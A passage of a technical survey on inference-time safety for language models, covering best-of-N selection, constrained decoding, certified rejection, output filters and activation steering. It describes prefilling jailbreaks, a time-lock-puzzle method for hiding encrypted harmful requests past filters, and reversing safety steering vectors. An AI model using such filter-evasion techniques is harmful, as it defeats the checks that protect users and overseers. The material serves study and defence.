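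This last condition determines how many replies the system needs. With k replies, the probability that none is acceptable is at most (1 − γ)^k. About (1/γ) · ln(1/ε) replies are enough to keep this probability below the tolerated failure rate ε, or about 46 replies for γ = 10% and ε = 1%.

Whether a system can learn to choose good replies from a finite amount of data depends on the set of reward functions that might be the true one. The alignment dimension of this set is the largest number of pairs of replies for which every way of marking one reply in each pair as good and the other as bad matches some function in the set. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the system can learn to choose if and only if this dimension is finite. If it is infinite, there are always new pairs for which the training data can't be used to tell which reply is good.

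Their algorithm learns to compare two replies, then runs a tournament among the candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad reply is correct, a good reply must win, because with B bad replies, each good one has at least B wins and each bad one can beat at most the other B − 1 bad ones.

Learning to choose an acceptable reply can be easier than learning the reward. Suppose reply A is acceptable for every prompt and reply B is acceptable only for some, with no pattern to which ones. No finite dataset is enough to learn when B is acceptable, but a system can choose well without learning this if it returns A whenever A is among the candidates.

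The work is purely theoretical and assumes that the labels are error-free and that the true reward function is in the set. It also leaves open the case closest to RLHF, in which people only say which of two replies they prefer. Its guarantee holds on average over prompts like those in training, as do the guarantees for fine-tuning.

### Prompts chosen by an attacker

Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies to each prompt separately, but ε and C vary between prompts, and an attacker can look for a prompt on which both are large. Suppose the reward model correctly ranks a harmful reply last, but a prompt raises that reply's probability to 90%. Best-of-4 then returns the harmful reply 66% of the time, and best-of-64 returns it 0.1% of the time. If the prompt raises the probability to 99.9%, best-of-64 returns the harmful reply 94% of the time.

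Lin and Zhang tested this with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 34% of the time against the same model with best-of-64. If each sample for every prompt independently had a 54% chance of being harmful, 64 harmful samples in a row would almost never occur. So for many prompts, either nearly all the samples were harmful or the reward model gave a harmful one the highest score.

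The paper's own method, gradient-guided reward optimisation (GGRO), adds tokens to the reply instead of relying only on what the model samples. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Where uncertainty is high, it inserts a token that the reward model's gradient favours, lets the model continue from there, and keeps the best of a few such attempts. This lowered the attack success rate to 26%. The reference model may almost never produce the inserted token, so the limit on how much more probable a reply can become no longer applies, and the result depends even more on the reward model. With the 3-billion-parameter model and its weaker reward model, the attacks succeeded 68% of the time without any defence, 66% with best-of-64 and 59% with GGRO.

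## Hard constraints and certified rejection during decoding

Scores from a reward model make some replies more likely than others, but they rarely rule a reply out. Decoding software can also enforce hard rules, by giving probability zero to every token that would break a formal grammar or by testing a finished reply and withholding it if it fails.

### How a grammar mask works

A grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings are valid, such as a rule that every opening bracket needs a closing one. During generation, a lexer groups the characters written so far into the words of the formal language. A parser tracks which rules those words have completed and which kinds of word can come next.

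*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language for calculations on binary numbers, in which "(bvand s t)" is a valid expression. After the model writes "(bv", the parser has processed the opening bracket and needs an operator. The lexer holds the unfinished word "bv", which could still become bvand, bvlshr or bvor. The mask therefore leaves the logits of "a", "l" and "o" unchanged, since each keeps one of these operators possible, and gives "x" probability zero because it fits none of them.

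The mask permits a token only if some valid string begins with the text so far plus that token. It permits the end marker only when the text is a valid string. Every output that ends with the marker is therefore valid, whatever the prompt.

An output that hits the length limit before the end marker has no such guarantee. In JSON, a common data format, a model could keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 requests that each required a function call of at most 128 tokens. With ordinary masking, about 95% of the JSON outputs were valid.

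Their own mask also accounts for the remaining length. Before generation, the software works backwards from the valid endings and records which parser states can still reach one in the tokens that remain. It then blocks every token that leads to any other state. All outputs were valid, and generation took 10% longer than with no constraint, compared with 8% for the ordinary mask. The method requires a rule with a fixed number of states, which excludes unlimited nesting of brackets.

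### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

Masking guarantees valid outputs, but it can distort how often each one appears. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, a model writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so each of the 32 strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1. If the constraint removed the 15 invalid strings and preserved the relative probabilities of the rest, each of the 17 valid strings would have a probability of 1/17.

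Masking gives a different result. The mask permits both digits at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the output has to be 00000.

| String | No constraint | Correct proportions | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings beginning with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

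Removing the invalid strings gives a model whose KL divergence from the reference model is ln(32/17), or 0.63. This is the smallest divergence possible for any method that always produces valid strings. Masking gives a divergence of 1.39.

The distortion arises because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) discusses a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no sensible way to continue.

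The exact correction multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, sampling without the mask from then on, would complete a valid string. In the five-digit example, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the first digit is 0 with probability 1/17 and 1 with probability 16/17. For a real model, nobody can compute this chance exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation.

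### Correcting the proportions

Sampling without a mask until an output is valid gives the right proportions but can take very long. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to write test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 files were valid, so each valid file would take about 250 attempts.

Özgü and colleagues instead estimate the correction with a small model called SHIM. They generate 1,000 outputs from the language model without a mask. For each step, they record the parser state, the lexer state and the token chosen, and label the step by whether the finished output was valid. SHIM learns to predict that label. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of SHIM's prediction to the logit of each permitted token. The mask stays in place, so an error in SHIM can distort the proportions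 but cannot let an invalid token through.

They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for binary-number calculations. The KL divergence between the correct and produced distributions averaged 0.16 with masking alone and 0.04 with a simple version of SHIM. An output took 2.5 seconds with SHIM and 3.0 with masking, probably because SHIM avoids dead ends that force long completions. ASAp, an older method that updates its correction after every sample, took 16.6 seconds per output, and its divergence was still 0.35 at its limit of 100 samples. SHIM also improved on masking in three of four database queries. However, it needs a model that often writes valid outputs unaided. For the SQLite files, only about four of 1,000 training outputs would be valid.

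Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the proportions during generation. It generates several outputs, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it multiplies a particle's weight by the total probability that the unmasked model gives to the permitted tokens. It then tends to drop particles with low weights and duplicate those with high ones. In the five-digit example, a particle that begins with 1 keeps a weight of 1, while a particle that begins with 0 loses half its weight at each of the four remaining steps and ends with 1/16. Half the particles begin with each digit, so 00000 again gets 1 part in 17. With only a few particles, the result is approximate.

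Testing a slow rule on the whole vocabulary takes a long time, so Lipkin and colleagues also reduce the number of tokens checked. Their software draws a token, checks only that one, and draws again if it breaks the rule. On a pattern-matching task, this took 0.13 seconds per output instead of 6.9, with the same output distribution as a full mask. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the seconds per example in brackets. The score is the percentage of correct outputs, except for molecules, where it measures how drug-like they are.

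| Task | No constraint | Masking | Sequential Monte Carlo, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 (0.8) | 56.9 (1.1) | 60.8 (5.3) |
| JSON documents | 68.3 (2.4) | 78.1 (3.8) | 90.3 (10.5) |
| Formal statements of a goal | 3.2 (1.1) | 18.0 (0.8) | 52.8 (2.6) |
| Molecules | 15.0 (0.5) | 56.8 (0.6) | 56.8 (1.5) |
| Pattern matching | 57.0 (0.1) | 99.3 (0.1) | 99.0 (0.4) |

The correction helped in the first three tasks, where the step-by-step check catches some errors late, but made no difference in the last two, where the check is exact. On the database queries, the simpler method of writing ten complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones came close, scoring 60.0 in 2.8 seconds.

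Dang and colleagues report a similar pattern. With eight particles, adding a statistical model that predicts how likely a valid ending is raised accuracy on database queries from 67.2% to 69.1%, but their mask that counts the remaining tokens reached 69.0% without that model. In their timing tests, the statistical model slowed generation by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on its size.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from one masked output and revise it repeatedly. Each revision keeps a beginning of random length and regenerates the rest under the mask. The software then accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the model and the masked sampler are to produce each version. Suppose each revision in the five-digit example starts from scratch. The software always accepts a change from 00000 to a string beginning with 1, but accepts the reverse change with probability 1/16.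 After many revisions, the probability of 00000 approaches 1/17. The output is valid after every revision, so engineers can stop when they run out of time.

### What a grammar cannot express

A grammar classifies a string by its characters alone, but harm and dishonesty depend on facts outside the string. Emde and colleagues give the example of the reply "Once a year", which is a good answer to a question about tax reports but terrible advice on how often to shower. Similarly, the statement that a bridge is safe to cross may be true of one bridge and a lie about another.

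A list of banned words does not reliably separate harmful instructions from acceptable text. Warnings and refusals often need the same words, and a model can express harmful instructions in other words, another language or a code.

Formal rules can limit harm indirectly. An engineer can restrict an AI agent to a list of approved functions, and a token mask then guarantees that it calls no others. However, a valid call to a payment function can still send money to the wrong person.

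A badly chosen format can make harm more likely. If the grammar in the running example excludes the honest reply, perhaps because it permits only short verdicts, the mask removes that reply and doubles the probabilities of the others. The flattering reply rises from 45% to 90% and the harmful reply from 5% to 10%.

### A certificate from a model that never receives the prompt

Emde and colleagues' method, VALID, replaces the grammar with a second language model. This guide model, G, is small, and its training text comes only from the permitted domain, such as medical questions and answers. It computes how probable a reply is without receiving the user's prompt, so an attacker cannot influence it through the prompt. For a prompt x, the software does the following:

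1. It samples a reply y of N tokens from the main model, L.
2. It returns y if log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] is at most k·N, where k is a threshold chosen by the engineers.
3. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total. If every attempt fails, it abstains.

The certificate follows from the test in the second step. A reply passes only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

In any one attempt, the chance of sampling y and returning it is L(y|x) if y passes and zero if it fails. Either way, it is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With at most T attempts, the probability that the system M returns y therefore satisfies

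M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt. If an attacker's prompt makes a forbidden reply very likely under the main model, it also raises the ratio, and the reply fails the test. The reply can pass only if the prompt keeps the ratio low, which also keeps the reply rare.

Suppose k = 3, T = 5, and a forbidden reply has 20 tokens, to each of which the guide model gives a probability of 0.01. Then G(y) is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ and 2^(kN) is 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. The bound is

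1.15 × 10¹⁸ × 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²²

Each token multiplies the bound by 2³ × 0.01 = 0.08, so short replies get much weaker certificates. For a five-token reply with the same guide probabilities, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the guide model gives each token a probability above 1/8, as it might for text within its domain, the bound exceeds 1 and restricts nothing, which is what engineers want for permitted replies.

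The certificate limits the probability of each individual reply, not that of the whole forbidden set. Suppose a forbidden topic allows ten reasonable tokens at each of the 20 positions, and each resulting reply has the bound above. The bounds for these 10²⁰ replies add up to about 6%. With twelve reasonable tokens per position, the sum exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A certificate of 6 × 10⁻²² therefore means that no prompt can make the system reliably produce that particular text, but it does not guarantee that the system will stay off the topic.

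### How VALID performed

Emde and colleagues tried VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the guide models, trained from scratch, had 34 to 184 million. With k set so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the off-topic texts in each domain had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

For the medical system, they also found the setting at which every off-topic text in their test set had a certificate of at most 10⁻⁵. At this setting, with one attempt per prompt, the system rejected about 15% of permitted answers. The off-topic texts were answers to general questions, such as ones about geography, so the experiment tested whether the system stayed on its subject, not whether it was harmless.

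Stricter certificates reduced usefulness. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, the main model answered 73.4% correctly. When Emde and colleagues counted an answer only if VALID also accepted the correct explanation, the score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰. The operator in their earlier example needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹, close to the stricter of the two.

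VALID suits narrow services, where almost everything harmful is also off-topic. It protects little against harm within the domain, because the guide model has weak language understanding and may give similar probabilities to a correct dose and a fatal one. It also accepts "Once a year" as an answer to the question about showers if the reply is normal for its domain. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its reply, which would make some of these cases detectable. A general assistant's permitted domain includes almost every topic, so a guide model trained on all of it would exclude very little.

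### InferenceGuard: a theorem about the optimum, a search in practice

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee the safety of whole replies. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each reply a safety budget. A cost model scores the text as the language model writes it, and InferenceGuard subtracts each score from the budget. It tries to find the most helpful reply that does not use up the budget.

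The theorem concerns an idealised version of this problem, in which a reply that exhausts its budget incurs an infinite penalty. If a way of choosing tokens produced such a reply with any probability above zero, its average penalty would be infinite. So if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite average penalty, it must stay within the budget with probability 1, or "almost surely" in mathematical terms.

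The proof assumes that costs are never negative, so later text cannot restore a spent budget. It also assumes that a solution with a finite penalty exists and that the software has found the best one. Real software cannot search all possible replies, so InferenceGuard samples a limited number of continuations, keeps the most promising ones and repeats. It uses a large finite penalty. Where it cannot score unfinished text directly, a small trained network predicts whether the finished reply will stay within budget.

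Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They defined the safety rate as the share of replies whose total cost stayed within a budget of 10. The rate was 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3.

The theorem guarantees 100% for both, so the 9% of Alpaca replies that went over budget show how far the search was from the theoretical optimum. The network's estimate for an unfinished reply can be wrong, and the search can fail to find a safe continuation. For example, if only 1% of a model's continuations are safe, 64 independent samples contain no safe one about half the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not establish how many samples the search needs. Beaver's safety training makes safe continuations more common, which makes the search much easier.

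The 100% safety rate was also measured on a finite set of prompts. Even if all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset received safe replies, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so harm that it fails to detect does not lower the safety rate. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

### Filters on prompts and outputs

Most filters in use are classifiers without a certificate. A prompt filter blocks requests before they reach the model, and an output filter checks the reply, usually together with the prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's Llama Guard, the content filters in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and Nvidia's moderation tools as examples. Llama Guard sorts both prompts and replies into categories of unsafe content.

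An output filter that blocked every harmful reply would give the same kind of guarantee as a mask, but real filters miss some. If a filter catches 99% of the harmful replies in the running example, their probability falls from 5% to 0.05%. That is a large improvement for an ordinary user, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times would still have about a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful reply through, if each miss is independent.

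Ball and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, better engineering cannot always close this gap. For prompt filters, the proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

Suppose n = 77 and the task is to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, reaching 16 at the tenth step. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and millions of squarings, this shortcut takes a fraction of the time.

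The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. The attacker samples text from an ordinary language model, but uses these digits in place of random numbers. The text reads like any other harmless prompt.
3. The target model works out which digits produced the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

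A filter that runs much faster than the target model cannot solve the puzzle in the time it has, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. A filter as powerful as the model could solve it, but Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would itself need aligning, and that anyone with a trustworthy filter of this kind could use it in place of the model.

They prove that an output filter can fail even when it has more computing time than the model. They alter a harmless model so that its replies hide puzzles too long for any efficient filter to solve, then define harm so that the hidden content makes a reply harmful. The definition is artificial, but some real harms also show only in a reply's consequences. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm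 is easy to recognise.

The theorems show that some models defeat every efficient filter, which rules out a general proof that an outside filter can make any untrusted model safe. This applies to VALID too, because the hidden content is in normal-looking text, to which the guide model gives a normal probability. The theorems do not cover filters with access to the model's weights and activations. They also do not show that existing models defeat every efficient filter, and they give no failure rate for any filter in use. No one has reported an ordinary language model that decodes hidden puzzles in its prompts.

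### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

The puzzle is secure only if nobody can find the primes or speed up the squaring. The same kind of number n protects data in RSA, a widely used encryption system, so a fast way to factor such numbers would break both. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI system had broken RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that they were false.

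Anthropic's results, published on 30 November, concern lattice problems, another basis for encryption. One of the four papers describes a quantum attack on two encryption standards, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. According to Martin, the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Ball and colleagues mention lattice problems as an alternative basis for time-lock puzzles, because quantum computers could break the RSA version. The new attack does not help a filter that runs on an ordinary computer.

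Other findings remain secret. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that the warning came from unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. Despite its headline, Tangermann's (2026) *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* notes that no AI company has publicly announced a method for breaking systems like RSA.

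On the public evidence, the assumptions therefore still hold, though the RSA version is less certain than when Ball and colleagues wrote. The researchers also prove a version of their result that assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. There are many candidates, so breaking one encryption system would not refute this assumption. In this version, the attack defeats even filters more powerful than the model, but the attacker and the model must share a secret key, as they might if someone had planted a back door during training.

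### Is there a "harm floor"?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, look for a limit on filters in practice. They sent prompts about cyberattacks and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF to several models. Their simplest filter is best-of-N with up to 64 samples, ranked by a risk score instead of a reward. The table gives the percentage of returned replies they counted as harmful.

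| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42 | 28 | 26 |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31 | 18 | 15 |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24 | 12 | 9 |

Two other filters gave similar results. A more elaborate filter, which also looked for attack patterns and had a self-critique step, did not reduce the harmful rate to zero either. Dutt and colleagues conclude that the rate levels off above zero, at what they call a harm floor.

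The main weakness is the measurement of harm. A program, rather than a person, judged the replies. It checked for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions and technical terms for attacks, and for phrases typical of a refusal. It can count a sound lesson on protecting a website as harmful and miss dangerous advice in plain language. If it wrongly flags nearly every possible reply to some prompts, the measured rate of harm will stay above zero even if the filter lets nothing harmful through. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that the floors are not definitive lower bounds.

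The figures do not clearly level off either. For the largest model, the rate fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 samples, and nobody tested a larger number. The minimum harm that the paper proves for one class of filters also suggests a decline, because it is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of queries, and so shrinks towards zero as m grows.

Dutt and colleagues also state that any filter with a limited budget lets some harmful output through. This can be true only if the filter must return something the model wrote. The simplest filter in the experiment always returned one of its samples, even when all of them scored badly. A filter that may abstain, as VALID does, can reduce the rate of harmful output to zero by rejecting everything, so a useful test has to measure how many harmless requests a filter rejects as well as how much harm it lets through.

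## Editing activations: how steering vectors are found and applied

Activation editing acts inside the model's layers, earlier than masks and filters. None of the thousands of numbers in an activation has an obvious meaning, so engineers must first find which change makes replies more honest or less toxic, for example. They usually use a steering vector, which points from activations typical of the unwanted behaviour towards activations typical of the wanted one.

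### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. For an activation h and a direction v̂ of length 1, this strength is the projection

v̂ · h = v̂₁h₁ + v̂₂h₂ + …

In a two-dimensional example, the activation h = (5, 0) has a projection of 3 onto the unit steering vector v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2v̂ to h raises the projection to 5 and doesn't change the component of h perpendicular to v̂.

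The idea is older than large language models. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The pattern does not hold consistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

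Some of the evidence from language models comes from linear probes, which are classifiers that use only a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my" and "your" pieces were 99% accurate, because the model represented the board linearly relative to the player whose turn it was.

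A successful probe shows only that an activation contains certain information. Editing the activation tests whether the model uses that information. In 2024, researchers found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in its replies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that other teams have found directions for places, dates and the truth of statements.

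Some concepts cannot be represented by a single direction. In several models, the days of the week lie on a two-dimensional circle, so no single direction leads from Monday to Sunday. The numbers used in addition lie on a spiral. Lee and colleagues also describe a study that found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, but not between companies and their chief executives. The linear relations tended to be those whose words often occur together in the training text.

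The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is therefore false. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, layer, concept and test data. Engineers need only a claim this specific to steer a model, but they have to test it again for each behaviour and each model.

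Theory gives limited help in choosing which layer to edit. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects reading a concept with a probe to changing it with a vector, but its analysis applies only to the last layer. In experiments, the clearest linear structure usually appears in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

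A probe and a steering vector also differ, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that they respond differently to a change of units. If every number in the activations doubles, a steering vector computed as the difference between honest and dishonest activations doubles too, but a probe's weights must halve to give the same reading.

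Suppose honest and dishonest activations differ by (1, 1), but the second number also varies widely with the topic. A good probe relies almost entirely on the first number, so its weights are close to (1, 0). If we add (1, 0) to a dishonest activation, the probe will classify it as honest, but we will have made only half of the change.

Directions can also interfere with each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that, under the hypothesis, the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so moving an activation along one also moves it slightly along others. Some of these overlaps affect safety. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) cites a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful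 requests.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

One early method, the Plug and Play Language Model (2020), used a separate classifier to adjust activations during generation. Another, by Subramani and colleagues (2022), used gradient descent to find steering vectors and needed a new search for each target sentence.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that a steering vector can be computed from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In their method, activation addition, the software runs the model on both prompts, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the second set from the first. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, a model that had continued "I hate you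 because" with an insult wrote a declaration of love instead.

Activation addition changed the topic of generated text more than its toxicity. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the method lowered the average toxicity score only from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, an open model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3.

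Two related approaches date from the same year. In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues used probes to find the attention heads (parallel units within an attention step) that best distinguish true statements from false ones, then shifted only those heads' activations. In representation engineering, Zou and colleagues developed several techniques for locating and controlling concepts such as honesty in a model's activations. Researchers now often call the whole field representation engineering.

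A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, average over hundreds of pairs:

1. They take questions with two possible answers, A and B, and make two prompts from each. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the opposite letter. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.
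2. They run the model on both prompts and record the activation at layer L, at the position of the answer letter.
3. They subtract one activation from the other and average the differences over all n pairs.
4. During generation, the software adds this average, multiplied by a strength c, at every position after the user's prompt.

In symbols, with a⁺ for the activation when the answer shows the behaviour and a⁻ for the other:

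v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

h_new = h + c · v

Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's largely cancels whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic of the question. The effect of the answer letter remains, because the activation for "A" always differs from the one for "B". Averaging the differences across pairs cancels this effect too, but only if A shows the behaviour about as often as B does. For example, suppose the first number in an activation reflects the behaviour and the second reflects the letter. A pair in which A shows the behaviour might give a difference of (2, 1), and a pair in which B shows it might give (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which leaves only the behaviour.

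Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer to find the best one. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the network, and steering worked best around layer 13. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15.

They then tested the 13-billion-parameter model on 50 new questions for each of seven behaviours. Adding the vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the matching answer for six of them. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction by people, it rose from 57% to 83%, and for hallucination from 54% to 78%. For sycophancy it fell from 63% to 60%. Larger strengths made the model's free-form text noticeably worse. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

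### What a vector does to the probabilities

The effect is easiest to follow when the software adds the vector to the final activation, just before the model computes its logits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* gives the formula for this case:

logits = W(h + u) + b

Here u is the added vector, and W and b are the fixed weights of the output layer. W has one row for each token, and adding u shifts each token's logit by the dot product of its row with u. Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and the rows for the honest, flattering and harmful replies in the running example are (1, 3), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). Adding u = (2, 0) shifts their logits by +2, 0 and −2.

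This multiplies the honest reply's probability by e², or 7.39, and the harmful reply's by 0.135. After division by the new total, the honest reply has a probability of about 89%, the flattering reply 11% and the harmful reply 0.16%. Other strengths give the following results:

| Strength | Honest | Flattering | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.6% | 50.7% | 41.6% |
| 0 (reference model) | 50% | 45% | 5% |
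| 0.5 | 74.4% | 24.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 10.8% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.003% |

The first row shows the effect of subtracting the vector. Anyone who can edit the activations can use a vector meant for safety to make harmful replies more common.

The same vector also changes answers to unrelated questions. Suppose the model answers a factual question correctly 80% of the time, and the vector shifts the right answer's logit by −0.5 and the wrong answer's by +0.5. The odds of a right answer fall from 4:1 to about 1.5:1, so accuracy falls to about 60%. The extraction procedure does not prevent this, because the contrasting prompts contained no such questions.

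When engineers add a steering vector in a middle layer, later layers transform it in ways that depend on the prompt. The resulting shift in the logits therefore varies too, so engineers usually choose the vector's strength by trial and error.

### Finding the vector in other ways

Engineers can train a steering vector instead of computing it by subtraction. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* does this separately for each prompt, at the time of use. The method samples several replies, scores them with a reward function, and adjusts a vector at each token position to make high-scoring replies more probable. It repeats these steps several times and returns the best reply it found.

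A penalty keeps the vectors from moving the model too far. The full KL divergence over whole replies is hard to differentiate, so the penalty approximates it as half the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. This approximation is accurate only for small edits. In the running example, shifts of +2, 0 and −2 give 0.70, twice the true divergence of 0.35, while shifts a tenth as large give 0.0070, close to the true 0.0066. In tests with four models, the method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

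Representation fine-tuning, which Braun also describes, trains a formula in place of a fixed vector:

h_new = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R defines a few directions. The edit replaces the activation's projections onto them, Rh, with new values, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. R, W and b come from training, and the size of the edit depends on the activation.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without needing contrasting prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Engineers can steer the model by increasing the amount of one feature in its activations.

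Researchers can also use the list of features to see a steering vector's side effects. In SAE-targeted steering, they learn to predict how a steering vector will change every feature on the list. They then build a vector that increases the intended feature and changes the others as little as possible.

### Changing the edit instead of the vector

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it needs correction. Other edits depend on the activation. Projecting a direction out removes the activation's whole component along it:

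h_new = h − (v̂ · h) v̂

In the earlier example with h = (5, 0) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), this gives (3.2, −2.4), whose projection onto v̂ is zero. Theorems on concept erasure address when such an edit removes all linear information about a concept.

Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi and colleagues (2024) used one vector for both kinds of edit when they studied how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added the vector to activations, an edit that depends on the vector's length, and projected it out, which depends only on its direction. Both edits worked, but they test different claims.

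Capping a projection is gentler than projecting it out. The software sets a maximum and changes only activations that exceed it:

h_new = h − max(0, v̂ · h − maximum) v̂

If the maximum is 4, a projection of 7 is reduced to 4, while a projection of 3 is unchanged. Control barrier functions, a tool from control theory, similarly keep activations inside a learned safe region.

Another option is to edit only when a probe detects the unwanted behaviour. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, let the probe set the strength as well. For each token, it gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the software computes

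h_new = (1 − g) · h + g · (edited h)

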